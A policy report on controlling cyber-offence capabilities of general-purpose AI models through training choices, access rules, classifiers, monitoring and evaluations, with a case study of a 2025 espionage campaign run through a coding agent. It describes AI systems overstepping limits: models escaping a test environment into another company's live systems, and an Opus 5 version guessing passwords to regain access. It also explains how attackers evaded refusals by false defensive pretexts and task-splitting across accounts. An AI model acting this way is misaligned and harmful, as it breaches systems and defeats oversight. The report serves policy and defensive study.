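# Governing the cyber-offence risk of general-purpose AI models through access, deployment and evaluation

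## How a general-purpose model becomes a cyber risk, and where it can be controlled

A general-purpose AI model is one trained for a wide range of tasks, from drafting letters to writing software. A model that can write and debug programs can also search them for security flaws, and the strongest models of 2026 can exploit some of those flaws to break into systems. Security specialists call this capability dual use because it serves both defence and attack. The harmful use, cyber offence, means gaining unauthorised access to computer systems, damaging them or stealing from them.

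Developers and governments have tried to limit offensive uses of these models while preserving defensive ones, but the two are hard to separate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that tools for protecting networks and tools for breaking into them both rely on automated searches for flaws. Overly broad restrictions can therefore slow defenders down and leave a country less secure.

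### Vulnerabilities, exploits and zero-days

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a vulnerability as a weakness that is open to exploitation or misuse. This is one of several definitions collected by CERT/CC, a software-security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. For example, if a make of garden shed has a door latch that does not quite catch in cold weather, the bad latch is the vulnerability. An exploit is a working way of turning the flaw into access, such as lifting the handle while pulling to open the door without a key. Until the manufacturer hears about the latch, the flaw is a zero-day, because the people who could fix it have had zero days to do so. In NIST's glossary, a *zero day attack* is one that exploits a previously unknown flaw in hardware, firmware or software.

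Someone who discovers a software flaw can report it to the vendor or exploit it, and the knowledge is the same in both cases. The vendor may ask for a demonstration, since a flaw that only looks exploitable might not justify a fix. Software companies also hire penetration testers to attack their own systems, and those testers often build a real exploit to prove that a flaw matters.

Repairing a software flaw also takes time. The developer has to write a patch, and every user has to install it. Between the patch's release and its installation, anyone who reads the patch notice knows which versions of the program are vulnerable. A single flaw may be present in millions of copies, many of them reachable over the internet.

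A language model reduces the effort of searching for vulnerabilities, but does not change how the search works in principle. Debugging means reading code, guessing where its behaviour departs from what the programmer intended, and running a test to find out. Hunting for vulnerabilities is the same work, limited to departures that breach security. A model can therefore gain this skill as part of general coding ability, and Anthropic's Claude Opus models acquired it without being trained specifically on security tasks.

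The harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions, adds to the model's cyber capability. It lets the model run a program, read the result and try again, for hours if necessary. Outside testers have reportedly used harnesses to bring out more cyber capability than pre-release tests had measured, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### From training to testing

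A developer has the first chance to intervene, during training, when nobody else has much say. It chooses the data and practice tasks and can leave out security tasks, much as some developers exclude data on pathogens. But it cannot directly choose how far a model's general ability will carry over to a field it was not trained in. Anthropic asked its models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. It had not explicitly trained them for this task, yet its strongest models beat specialised protein models at it.

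A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Testers often run it with the model's safeguards switched off so that refusals do not hide the model's abilities. One such test measures how many published vulnerabilities a model can rediscover on its own. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that, on a set of 1,829 vulnerabilities, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and its Claude Opus 5.5, without safeguards, rediscovered 81.3%. A more demanding test uses a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which the model attempts an attack of many steps.

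Scores of either kind can be too high if the answers were in the training data, and too low if the testers use a poor harness or give up early. Tests also only inform whoever decides about release, and do not themselves restrict the model.

Developers test their own models, hire outside companies to test them, and give government testers access. The UK's government tester is the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Cabinet Office, whose mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. According to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), the government announced the change of name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, along with a stronger focus on security. AISI also studies chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems, and develops both tests and mitigations. Its cyber team builds cyber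 ranges and examines models before their release, and a job notice for the team, *Expression of Interest*, gives Claude Mythos Preview as an example of such a model.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Department of Commerce. It too began as an AI Safety Institute, and NIST dates the change to June 2025. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most of its work on AI models appeared under the name CAISI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit includes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, including cyber capabilities. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and CAISI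 has since renegotiated them, as MeriTalk reported. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements later, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

In August 2026 the White House also completed a framework, again voluntary, for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). CAISI has few resources for such work. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and in November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story. It still issues guidance, such as a draft on measuring how much AI helps its users, on which NIST is taking comments until February 2027.

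### Who gets the model

An access control is a rule about who may use a model, or a more permissive version of it. Under trusted access, a developer loosens the restrictions for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Governments can also impose access rules. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) examines this episode at length.

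Anthropic's product names follow its access rules, and three of them need explaining:

- **Opus** is a line of Claude models on general release.
- **Mythos** is a restricted line with stronger cyber skills. The earliest version, Claude Mythos Preview, went in April 2026 to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software.
- **Fable** is the same underlying model as Mythos, which Anthropic releases to the public behind stricter safeguards.

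The first Fable, Claude Fable 5, came out in June 2026 together with Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November versions are again one model, with Fable open to all users and Mythos to organisations that apply and qualify. The two products thus differ in the controls around the model, not in its training.

A developer can also give customers it has not vetted access to a restricted model for a single job. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic's business customers can use Mythos 5.2 without passing the cyber verification, but only inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether anyone has fixed them.

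### What happens while it runs

Deployment safeguards act while the model is in use. The model may refuse a request, or a classifier, a separate automated filter, may flag or block the request or the answer. On Fable 5.2, the classifiers block requests for penetration testing and exploit writing, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. They also block penetration testers with legitimate contracts, because classifiers act on requests that look dangerous, and honest and dishonest users can phrase a request identically.

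Monitoring is slower but covers more. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread across many requests. Developers can also ban accounts they link to known malicious actors.

People who want to get past these measures look for a jailbreak, a way to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. In tests, sophisticated attackers with ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). This is one reason developers layer several measures. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to rule out every general-purpose jailbreak. It says it aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

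The customer also has controls at this stage. An organisation that uses a model decides which files, passwords and networks the model can reach, which actions need a person's approval, and who reads the logs. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that any organisation can practise this kind of containment on its own systems without owning a frontier model.

### Whether the weights are public

Almost everything a developer can do after training depends on the model running on computers that the developer or its partners control. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, anyone can download the model, modify it and run it on their own computers. Attackers can use such an open-weight model offline, where no provider can monitor their traffic or close their accounts, and users with some expertise can remove the refusals it was trained to give.

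Governments can still test models after publication, and CAISI has assessed several from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai. Governments can use the results to warn defenders about coming threats, but they cannot recall copies that have already been distributed.

Because so many actors share control, it is easy to lose track of who is responsible. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), by an international group with co-leads at two Beijing institutions and the University of Cambridge, proposes assigning responsibility according to each actor's actual control over models, interfaces, permissions and applications. Few governments are ready to check this. Of the 24 countries the group assessed, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for constraining what AI systems may do and controlling their deployment.

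### Three sources of risk

A customer may deliberately use a model to do harm. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding agent, a model combined with software that lets it carry out programming work largely by itself, for an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations. Because such an attacker works through the developer's own service, the developer has a chance to notice the activity and cut it off.

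Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without an account and without sending traffic that the developer could inspect. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and planned to publish its weights that month. AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the model and found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), scientists broadly expected in August that Mythos-level cyber skills would spread, in some cases through open models with ineffective safeguards, and disrupt cybersecurity within months.

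A model can also cause harm without anyone intending an attack, by exceeding its bounds during authorised work. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, during a test with reduced safeguards, had escaped an environment the company believed was isolated and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. Much of the press wrote that the models had "gone rogue", a phrase Woodward and Rogoyski reject because it draws attention away from the people who reduced the safeguards and relied on inadequate isolation. The AI Security Institute, a government tester, has also published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during one of its routine cyber tests. Limits on what models could reach would have made a difference in a case like OpenAI's, but checking a customer's identity would not, because the user was the developer itself.

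Withholding cyber training is the only measure that might, if it worked, reduce the danger from all three directions, because a model without cyber skills is of little use to an attacker and less likely to break into systems by accident. The first question about the record of 2025 and 2026 is whether this measure is enough. The second is how the other controls compare in what they achieved, how they failed, and how much they hindered defenders who wanted the same skills for repair.

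## Claude Opus models developed without cyber training

Withholding cyber training is an attractive idea because nobody would need to police attacks by a model that never learned to carry them out. Anthropic tried versions of this on three Opus models in 2026 and published test results for the latest two alongside those of its stronger Mythos line. The outcome was mixed. Opus 5, which had no deliberate cyber training, finds software flaws about as often as Mythos 5 and performed similarly in a government tester's simulated network attacks, but it is clearly worse at turning a flaw into a working exploit.

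### From side effect to restraint

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said it had trained the model to be good at code and that the model's skill at cyber offence was a side effect. Anthropic considered the increase in capability large enough to keep the model off general release.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview came out about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure exploit development, which starts from a known flaw. Epoch AI was less sure about progress in finding flaws. Earlier models were already good at that, and the organisations that received Mythos Preview probably also spent much more on searching, so a surge in reported flaws does not show how much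 the model itself added.

If Anthropic's account is right, a developer can end up with a dangerous cyber model without aiming for one. Opus 4.7, released later in April, was Anthropic's first attempt to limit a model's cyber capabilities through training. The company experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" them, meaning to lower them more than the model's other abilities. The UK's AISI tests models on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden string. On the hardest tier, Opus 4.7 solved 48.6% of the tasks and Mythos Preview solved 68.6%. This gap does not show that the effort worked, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4, another strong model of that spring, scored 52.4%. Without a version of Opus 4.7 trained in the usual way to compare it with, an outsider cannot tell how much the effort lowered its cyber capabilities.

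Anthropic left cyber tasks out of training for Opus 4.8, released on 28 May 2026, and Opus 5, released on 24 July. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes both omissions as intentional. Anthropic gives a similar account of Sonnet 5, a cheaper model from the same summer, and attributes whatever cyber skill it has to general ability.

Leaving cyber exercises out of training is a mild form of restraint. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 lists the model's training material as public web text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The public web holds a great deal of writing about security, and Anthropic's description of how it cleaned the data does not mention removing any of it. The training data could therefore have included plenty of material about exploits, even though Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cyber exercises.

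### Five tests of finding and exploiting flaws

Anthropic ran five cyber tests on Opus 5 with its safeguards switched off. Only one, OSS-Fuzz, requires the model to find a flaw without any hint about where it might lie. Anthropic built it on a Google project of the same name that continuously tests open-source software. The model receives an entry point into a fully patched program. The test includes about 830 of these entry points, drawn from 228 projects. A crash that corrupts memory scores 0.2, and the score rises with the model's control over the program, up to 1.0 for controlling what the program does next.

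Three tests start from known flaws:

- ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable version and the patch that repairs it, and the test counts how many of 16 milestones it reaches on the way to running code of its own choosing.
- Firefox 147 starts from 50 categories of crash that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found in that version of the browser. The model has five tries at each, and must work out which crashes are usable before building an exploit. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, has since patched the flaws, and the test environment lacks some of the browser's normal defences.
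- ExploitGym, which researchers at UC Berkeley built with several universities and AI companies, has 869 real flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code and an input that triggers the flaw, and must use that flaw to read a secret it has no permission to see.

The fifth test, CyScenarioBench, comes from the company Irregular and measures planning across a whole operation. The model works through a simulated network with defensive monitoring and simulated employees, and has to recover from its own mistakes. Anthropic used nine of the test's challenges.

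| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with the top score | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| ExploitBench: average milestones reached, of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
| ExploitBench: full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Firefox 147: tries with at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147: full exploits in 250 tries | 22 | 131 | 221 |
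| CyScenarioBench: average solve rate | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The ExploitBench milestones come from runs in which the harness prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped early. The count of full exploits also includes runs without these prompts.

Opus 5 nearly matches Mythos 5 on measures that reward finding a flaw or getting partway to an exploit, but falls behind on those that require a complete exploit. It closed almost all of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 in flaws found in OSS-Fuzz, but only about three quarters of the gap in full exploits on ExploitBench and just over half on Firefox 147. The relative gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is widest in the top OSS-Fuzz scores, but these are also the weakest evidence, because even Mythos 5 took full control of fewer than 2% of the targets.

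Anthropic published its ExploitGym results as a chart rather than a table of counts. It describes Opus 5 as far better than Opus 4.8 and as approaching Mythos 5 when each attempt has a two-hour limit. The marking has a weakness, because a successful exploit counts only if it uses the intended flaw, and the model being tested makes that judgement itself.

Anthropic's announcement says that Opus 5 comes close to Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but remains "substantially behind" at exploiting them. The figures support this, but they also show that avoiding cyber training did little to stop the Opus models' cyber capabilities from improving. Anthropic says it kept cyber tasks out of the training of both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, yet the number of full exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 with Opus 4.8 to 99 with Opus 5 in under two months.

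### A smaller gap on simulated networks

AISI tested an earlier snapshot of Opus 5 on three cyber ranges and found that it performed similarly to both Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic, which reproduces AISI's findings word for word, had found a larger difference between the models.

On The Last Ones, a range that imitates a company network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts. On Doing Life, a similar network with some basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any previous model, although it completed fewer steps on average than either Mythos model. It did not finish Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system, but got further on average than Mythos 5. Only Mythos Preview had completed that range, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that Opus 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it has a foothold inside.

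Opus 5 lags at writing exploits but keeps up on the ranges, possibly because they contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. A patient, organised attacker can get a long way with those and may seldom need to build a difficult exploit from scratch. If so, exploit writing, Opus 5's weakest skill, matters less in an attack on a poorly maintained network, which is probably the kind most exposed to attack.

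This explanation does not account for the results on CyScenarioBench, which also tests long operations across a network and where Mythos 5 solved 47.0% and Opus 5 33.7%. Defences may partly explain why the two tests' results differ, because CyScenarioBench has monitoring that responds to the attacker, while AISI's ranges record detections without acting on them. AISI also ran few attempts and did not test the version that Anthropic released. Still, for a small organisation with nobody watching its network, AISI's result is more relevant, and it gives little reason to think that avoiding cyber training made Opus 5 safer.

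### Why the skill carries over

Searching for security flaws is a form of debugging, so a model practises it whenever it fixes ordinary bugs. A developer that wants a good coding model has to train it to fix such bugs.

In one of Anthropic's examples of what Opus 5 does well, the model found the root cause of a real bug in a popular open-source package manager and fixed a case that the community's own patch had missed. Noticing what a patch has missed is useful to maintainers and equally useful to anyone who wants to break into systems that have installed it.

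Persistence learned on other tasks is also useful in cyber-attacks that take many steps. In one task, Opus 5 had to rebuild a machine part from a drawing it could not view directly, so it wrote its own software to extract the shapes from the image. Anthropic reports that during internal use, an intermediate version of Opus 5 was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. The model was trying to finish its work, and nobody had asked it to attack the service. Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions, or to enter a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. But a developer could remove every security exercise from training and still produce this behaviour, because it comes from rewarding models for finishing difficult tasks.

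AISI similarly read its capture-the-flag results as a sign that offensive skill emerges from general progress in autonomy, reasoning and coding. Anthropic's cheaper Sonnet models fit this pattern. Sonnet 5 produced no full exploits on ExploitBench and solved 3.3% of CyScenarioBench. It also scored 10.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding work, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved for* (Constantin, 2026). Its successor, Sonnet 5.5, scored 70.6% on that coding test in September, and Anthropic rated its cyber capabilities as comparable to those of Opus 5. Coding and cyber skill rose together, but a correlation across two models is weak evidence about the cause, since Anthropic may have changed other parts of the training too.

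Transfer should be weakest for skills that ordinary programming seldom requires. A programmer who finds a crash usually wants to fix it, whereas an exploit developer wants to control it, often despite defences designed to prevent that. Controlling a crash takes specialised knowledge with few other uses. The theory therefore predicts a model that is strong at finding flaws and weaker at exploiting them, and Opus 5 matched this prediction.

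### What the restraint may have bought

SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic frames the gap in exploitation as deliberate. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also says the model is weaker at cyber offence partly because Anthropic avoided cyber training.

The comparison with Mythos 5 cannot establish that Opus 5 is worse at cyber exploitation because of how it was trained. The two models may differ in other ways, and Anthropic has not disclosed Opus 5's size, architecture or detailed training methods, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, so Opus 5 may well be a smaller model that is worse at the most difficult tasks of many kinds. However, it matches or beats Fable 5 on several tests of coding and office work, so a gap confined to cyber exploitation looks a little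 more like the effect of training.

The comparison also depends on whether Mythos 5 had targeted cyber training. Anthropic places it only modestly above Mythos Preview on cyber tests, and had described Mythos Preview's skill as a side effect of learning to code. If Mythos 5 acquired its skill in the same way, neither it nor the Opus models had targeted cyber training, so withholding that training from the Opus models cannot explain the difference. If Anthropic did give Mythos 5 security exercises, they could have caused the difference. A proper experiment would train two copies of one model on the same data with the same computing power, add security tasks to only one, and test both with the same harness.

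The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is easier to interpret. Neither had deliberate cyber training, yet Opus 5 is far more capable. A developer therefore cannot hold a model's cyber skill constant by leaving out such training while everything else improves. The comparison does not show how good Opus 5 would have been with cyber training.

Because Opus 5 was weaker at exploitation, whatever the reason, Anthropic could put looser classifiers on it than on Fable 5. Anthropic expected these classifiers to intervene about 85% less often, and it allowed every user to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which is a routine part of writing secure software.

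### Opus 5.5 and the end of the gap

The arrangement did not last long. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which it found substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests. Three weeks later it released Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model equalled or exceeded both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber test reported there. Anthropic also saw no indication that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities.

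*Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」公開 GPT-6 Astra・Opus 5との性能比較、サイバー能力と安全対策を整理* (三村, 2026), a Japanese article on the release, lists CyScenarioBench scores of 67.6% for Opus 5.5, 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 53.0% for Opus 5. The Opus 5 score is well above the 33.7% Anthropic published in July. Mythos 5's score also varies between publications. Epoch AI lists 36.7%, from Anthropic's launch post in June, while the July figure is 47.0%. Rankings within a single publication are therefore more reliable than changes between publications.

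Anthropic does not say in its summary of the cyber results for Opus 5.5 whether it continued to avoid cyber training, and the answer would change what the result means. If it did, general progress closed the exploitation gap in two months, and the restraint delayed the capability only briefly, if at all. If it did not, the jump may be partly due to deliberate training, and the earlier restraint looks more worthwhile. General ability also rose in the meantime, which is compatible with either explanation. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the model does most kinds of work as well as Fable 5.1, and that running it is 40% cheaper than running Opus 5.

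With the gap gone, Anthropic chose what it called a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it worked to reduce the number of harmless requests its classifiers block. It also tested the model as an agent without the additional safeguards used in production. In those tests, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, and refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic had relied partly on a weakness in Opus 5 to protect against misuse, so for Opus 5.5 it had to rely on the classifiers, which also blocked some harmless requests from defenders.

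### Removing the knowledge itself

A stricter developer could remove dangerous knowledge as well as leave out exercises. It could filter dangerous material out of the data before training, or try unlearning, which is further training meant to suppress something a model already knows. Both methods can provide better evidence than Anthropic's approach, because researchers can compare a treated model with an otherwise identical untreated one.

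In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan, Gopal and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning with multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They applied their method to Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model. Its score on the cyber questions fell from 44% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its score on a broad knowledge test fell by only one percentage point. However, the model also did worse on that test's ordinary computer security questions, so the method removed some knowledge that defenders would want.

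Unlearning of this kind may hide knowledge more than it deletes it. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki et al., 2024) reports recovering most of the hazardous capability, with little effort, from models treated with the same method. This may be tolerable for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but it is a serious problem for an open-weight model, which anyone can train further.

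Filtering has held up better, though the best-known result comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, filtering documents relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for some of them. The filtered models did poorly on questions about such weapons but kept their general abilities. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of further training. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

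Filtering training data may work less well for cyber offence. A developer can remove papers about a particular pathogen and lose little that most customers want. But if the transfer argument is right, much of what Opus 5 needed to find flaws came from code and from practice at debugging it, and no developer that sells a coding model will filter those out. Filtering looks more promising for exploit development, where the knowledge is more specialised and Opus 5 was already weaker. The multiple-choice tests cannot show whether filtering would work, because a model can lack the vocabulary of exploitation and still work out from the code why a program fails. A filtering experiment that measures working exploits from a strong coding model is still missing.

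### The case for teaching models to attack

The position paper *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) rejects restraint as a goal and proposes that developers deliberately train models for offence. It argues that tailored attacks used to require scarce human expertise, so attackers saved them for valuable targets and most organisations could assume they would be left alone. AI agents can attempt such attacks against thousands of targets and profit if only a few succeed. Filtered data, refusals and output filters do not stop an attacker who uses an open-weight model, gets around the safeguards or builds the capability independently. The paper concludes that if such attacks are coming regardless, defenders should master the techniques first.

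The evidence on exploitation gives this some support. When a tool reports thousands of possible flaws, maintainers have to work out which are real. Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill at building exploits, since a working exploit confirms that the flaw exists. Exploits also help show which flaws are severe enough to fix first. By this reasoning, Opus 5's weakness at exploitation hindered defenders as well as attackers, because it could find nearly as many flaws as Mythos 5 but was less able to prove that they mattered.

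The paper attaches conditions to its proposal. It calls for benchmarks that cover the whole course of an attack, and for agents trained to find unknown flaws in real software, in place of today's scripted workflows. Under its conditions, offensive agents would operate only inside audited cyber ranges. Developers would release them in stages according to capability, and distil what they learn into separate models that can only defend.

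Much depends on whether these conditions are realistic. Confining an agent to a range works only if the agent cannot get out. In July 2026, OpenAI believed its test environment was isolated, but its models reached Hugging Face's live systems. Staged release works only if the developer can keep the strongest version away from thieves and dishonest customers. The defence-only model is the hardest condition to reconcile with the Opus results, because Opus 5 became good at finding flaws, and fairly good at exploiting them, without deliberate training in either. A model trained on an expert attacker's findings would have much more to build on, and its developer would have to show that it had learned to recognise and repair flaws without also learning to exploit them.

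## The 2025 espionage campaign that used a commercial coding agent

General coding ability brings some offensive skill with it, so developers will keep selling models that can help attackers, and they need a way to notice when a model does. The best-documented case of such misuse predates Opus 4.7. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign run through Claude Code, its commercial coding agent. Anthropic named the group behind the campaign GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

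According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from surveying networks to sorting stolen data.

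The operators had built software that divided an attack into small technical jobs and passed them to many instances of Claude. People chose the targets and decided when to move from surveying a network to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

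Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with cyberattacks, so the operators falsely told it that they worked for legitimate security firms and that the job was defensive testing. Claude complied, but its output was unreliable. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its findings.

### Why a single request reveals little

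Suppose a customer asks a model to find which accounts on a server still accept an old password. An administrator might ask this after a colleague leaves, a penetration tester might ask it under contract, and a thief might ask it too. The difference is whether the server's owner agreed. The model can't tell this from the request, and it has no way to check a customer's claim to have permission.

Each of GTG-1002's jobs was ambiguous in this way and looked legitimate in isolation. The framework kept track of the whole operation, so no instance of Claude needed information about the purpose of its task. The group also spread the work over many accounts, so even someone who read everything one account had sent might have seen only harmless fragments. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, described this use of many accounts to Congress under oath in December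 2025, in testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

Many of the tools that Claude operated were open-source programs that defenders use every day, so training the model to refuse more requests would have made it less useful to security teams. Identity checks, which OpenAI and Anthropic later introduced for security professionals, provide some of the context needed to tell defenders from attackers. Looking at many requests together can also provide it.

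### What the provider could see and do

A company that hosts its own model can inspect the requests, the answers, and whatever the customer's software feeds back to the model. It can also see when each account is active and how fast it sends requests. Anthropic concluded from a sustained rate of several requests per second that the attack was largely automated. It also noticed that large amounts of data went into Claude while comparatively little text came out, which suggested that Claude was analysing stolen files for the group.

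Graham testified that Anthropic runs several automated detectors, including classifiers and the kind of pattern-matching rules that security teams use to recognise malicious software. One raised an alarm, and people began to investigate. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also gave technical traces of the attack to partners, including other AI developers with which it has sharing agreements, so that they could look for the same group on their own services.

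A ban cuts off the attacker's access to the model, and a notification may be how a victim first learns of the intrusion. Neither removes an intruder who is already inside a network. Anthropic found signs that GTG-1002 had passed its network access to other teams for longer operations, which would no longer have depended on Claude.

The control is also slow compared with the attack. Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm, then took ten days to map it, while Claude could get from a first scan to a foothold in a few hours. Better detectors can shorten the delay, and Anthropic said it was working on some, but some misuse has to happen before there is a pattern to detect. Classifiers that block requests as they arrive, which Anthropic later made much stricter for Claude Fable 5, avoid the delay but have less context to judge from.

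### How far to believe the account

Nearly everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reported that a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy called the attribution "unfounded speculation" and that no independent agency had confirmed it at the time. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* attributes the campaign to a group with a likely link to China. But MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attacks, compiles published reports, so its entry adds little independent support for the attribution.

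Anthropic's own evidence includes the group's choice of targets and the network it used to hide its location. The operators also kept Chinese office hours, with lunch breaks, and stopped for national holidays, although office hours are easy to fake. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said there was further evidence that he could not disclose.

In its public summary of 13 November 2025, Anthropic mistakenly overstated the attack's speed as thousands of requests per second. The company corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second.

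Much of the criticism concerned the claim that Claude had worked largely by itself. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, found the 90% figure hard to accept and thought existing automation could achieve similar efficiencies. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, agreed with critics that the attacks themselves were trivial, but thought they were missing the point because it was new for an AI to largely coordinate such attacks. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* quotes both.

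Klein conceded much of this in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part. He estimated that the operation would have taken a team of about ten without the AI, but he did not call it fully automatic. The 80 to 90% figure is a share of the tactical work during the attacks, so it apparently excludes building the framework.

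Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can". TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes him asking why the models gave these attackers what they wanted 90% of the time. But Anthropic's figure is the share of the work Claude did, including work that failed, and most of the attempted break-ins failed. Anthropic's account is therefore compatible with Claude being as erratic for GTG-1002 as for everyone else.

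Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had sped up and which ones ordinary tools could have done equally well. Finding out would require comparing similar operators with and without Claude. Klein's figure of a ten-person team is an estimate of that difference by the company that sells the model.

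Other critics wanted indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let an organisation check its own systems for the same intruder. Anthropic's report contained none, and Murray (2025) objected in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that defenders therefore could not find out whether they too had been victims. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research labs that had agreements with it. This did not help organisations without such agreements, unless Anthropic had already identified them as targets. Anthropic did publish indicators for several cases in its threat report of September 2026.

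Some people questioned Anthropic's motives. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Anthropic's competitor Meta, telling a US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". Anthropic did use the case politically when Graham cited it to Congress in support of restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which the company already favoured. However, the company also had to admit that its safeguards had failed and that customers of its product had robbed other organisations, so it seems unlikely to have invented the case.

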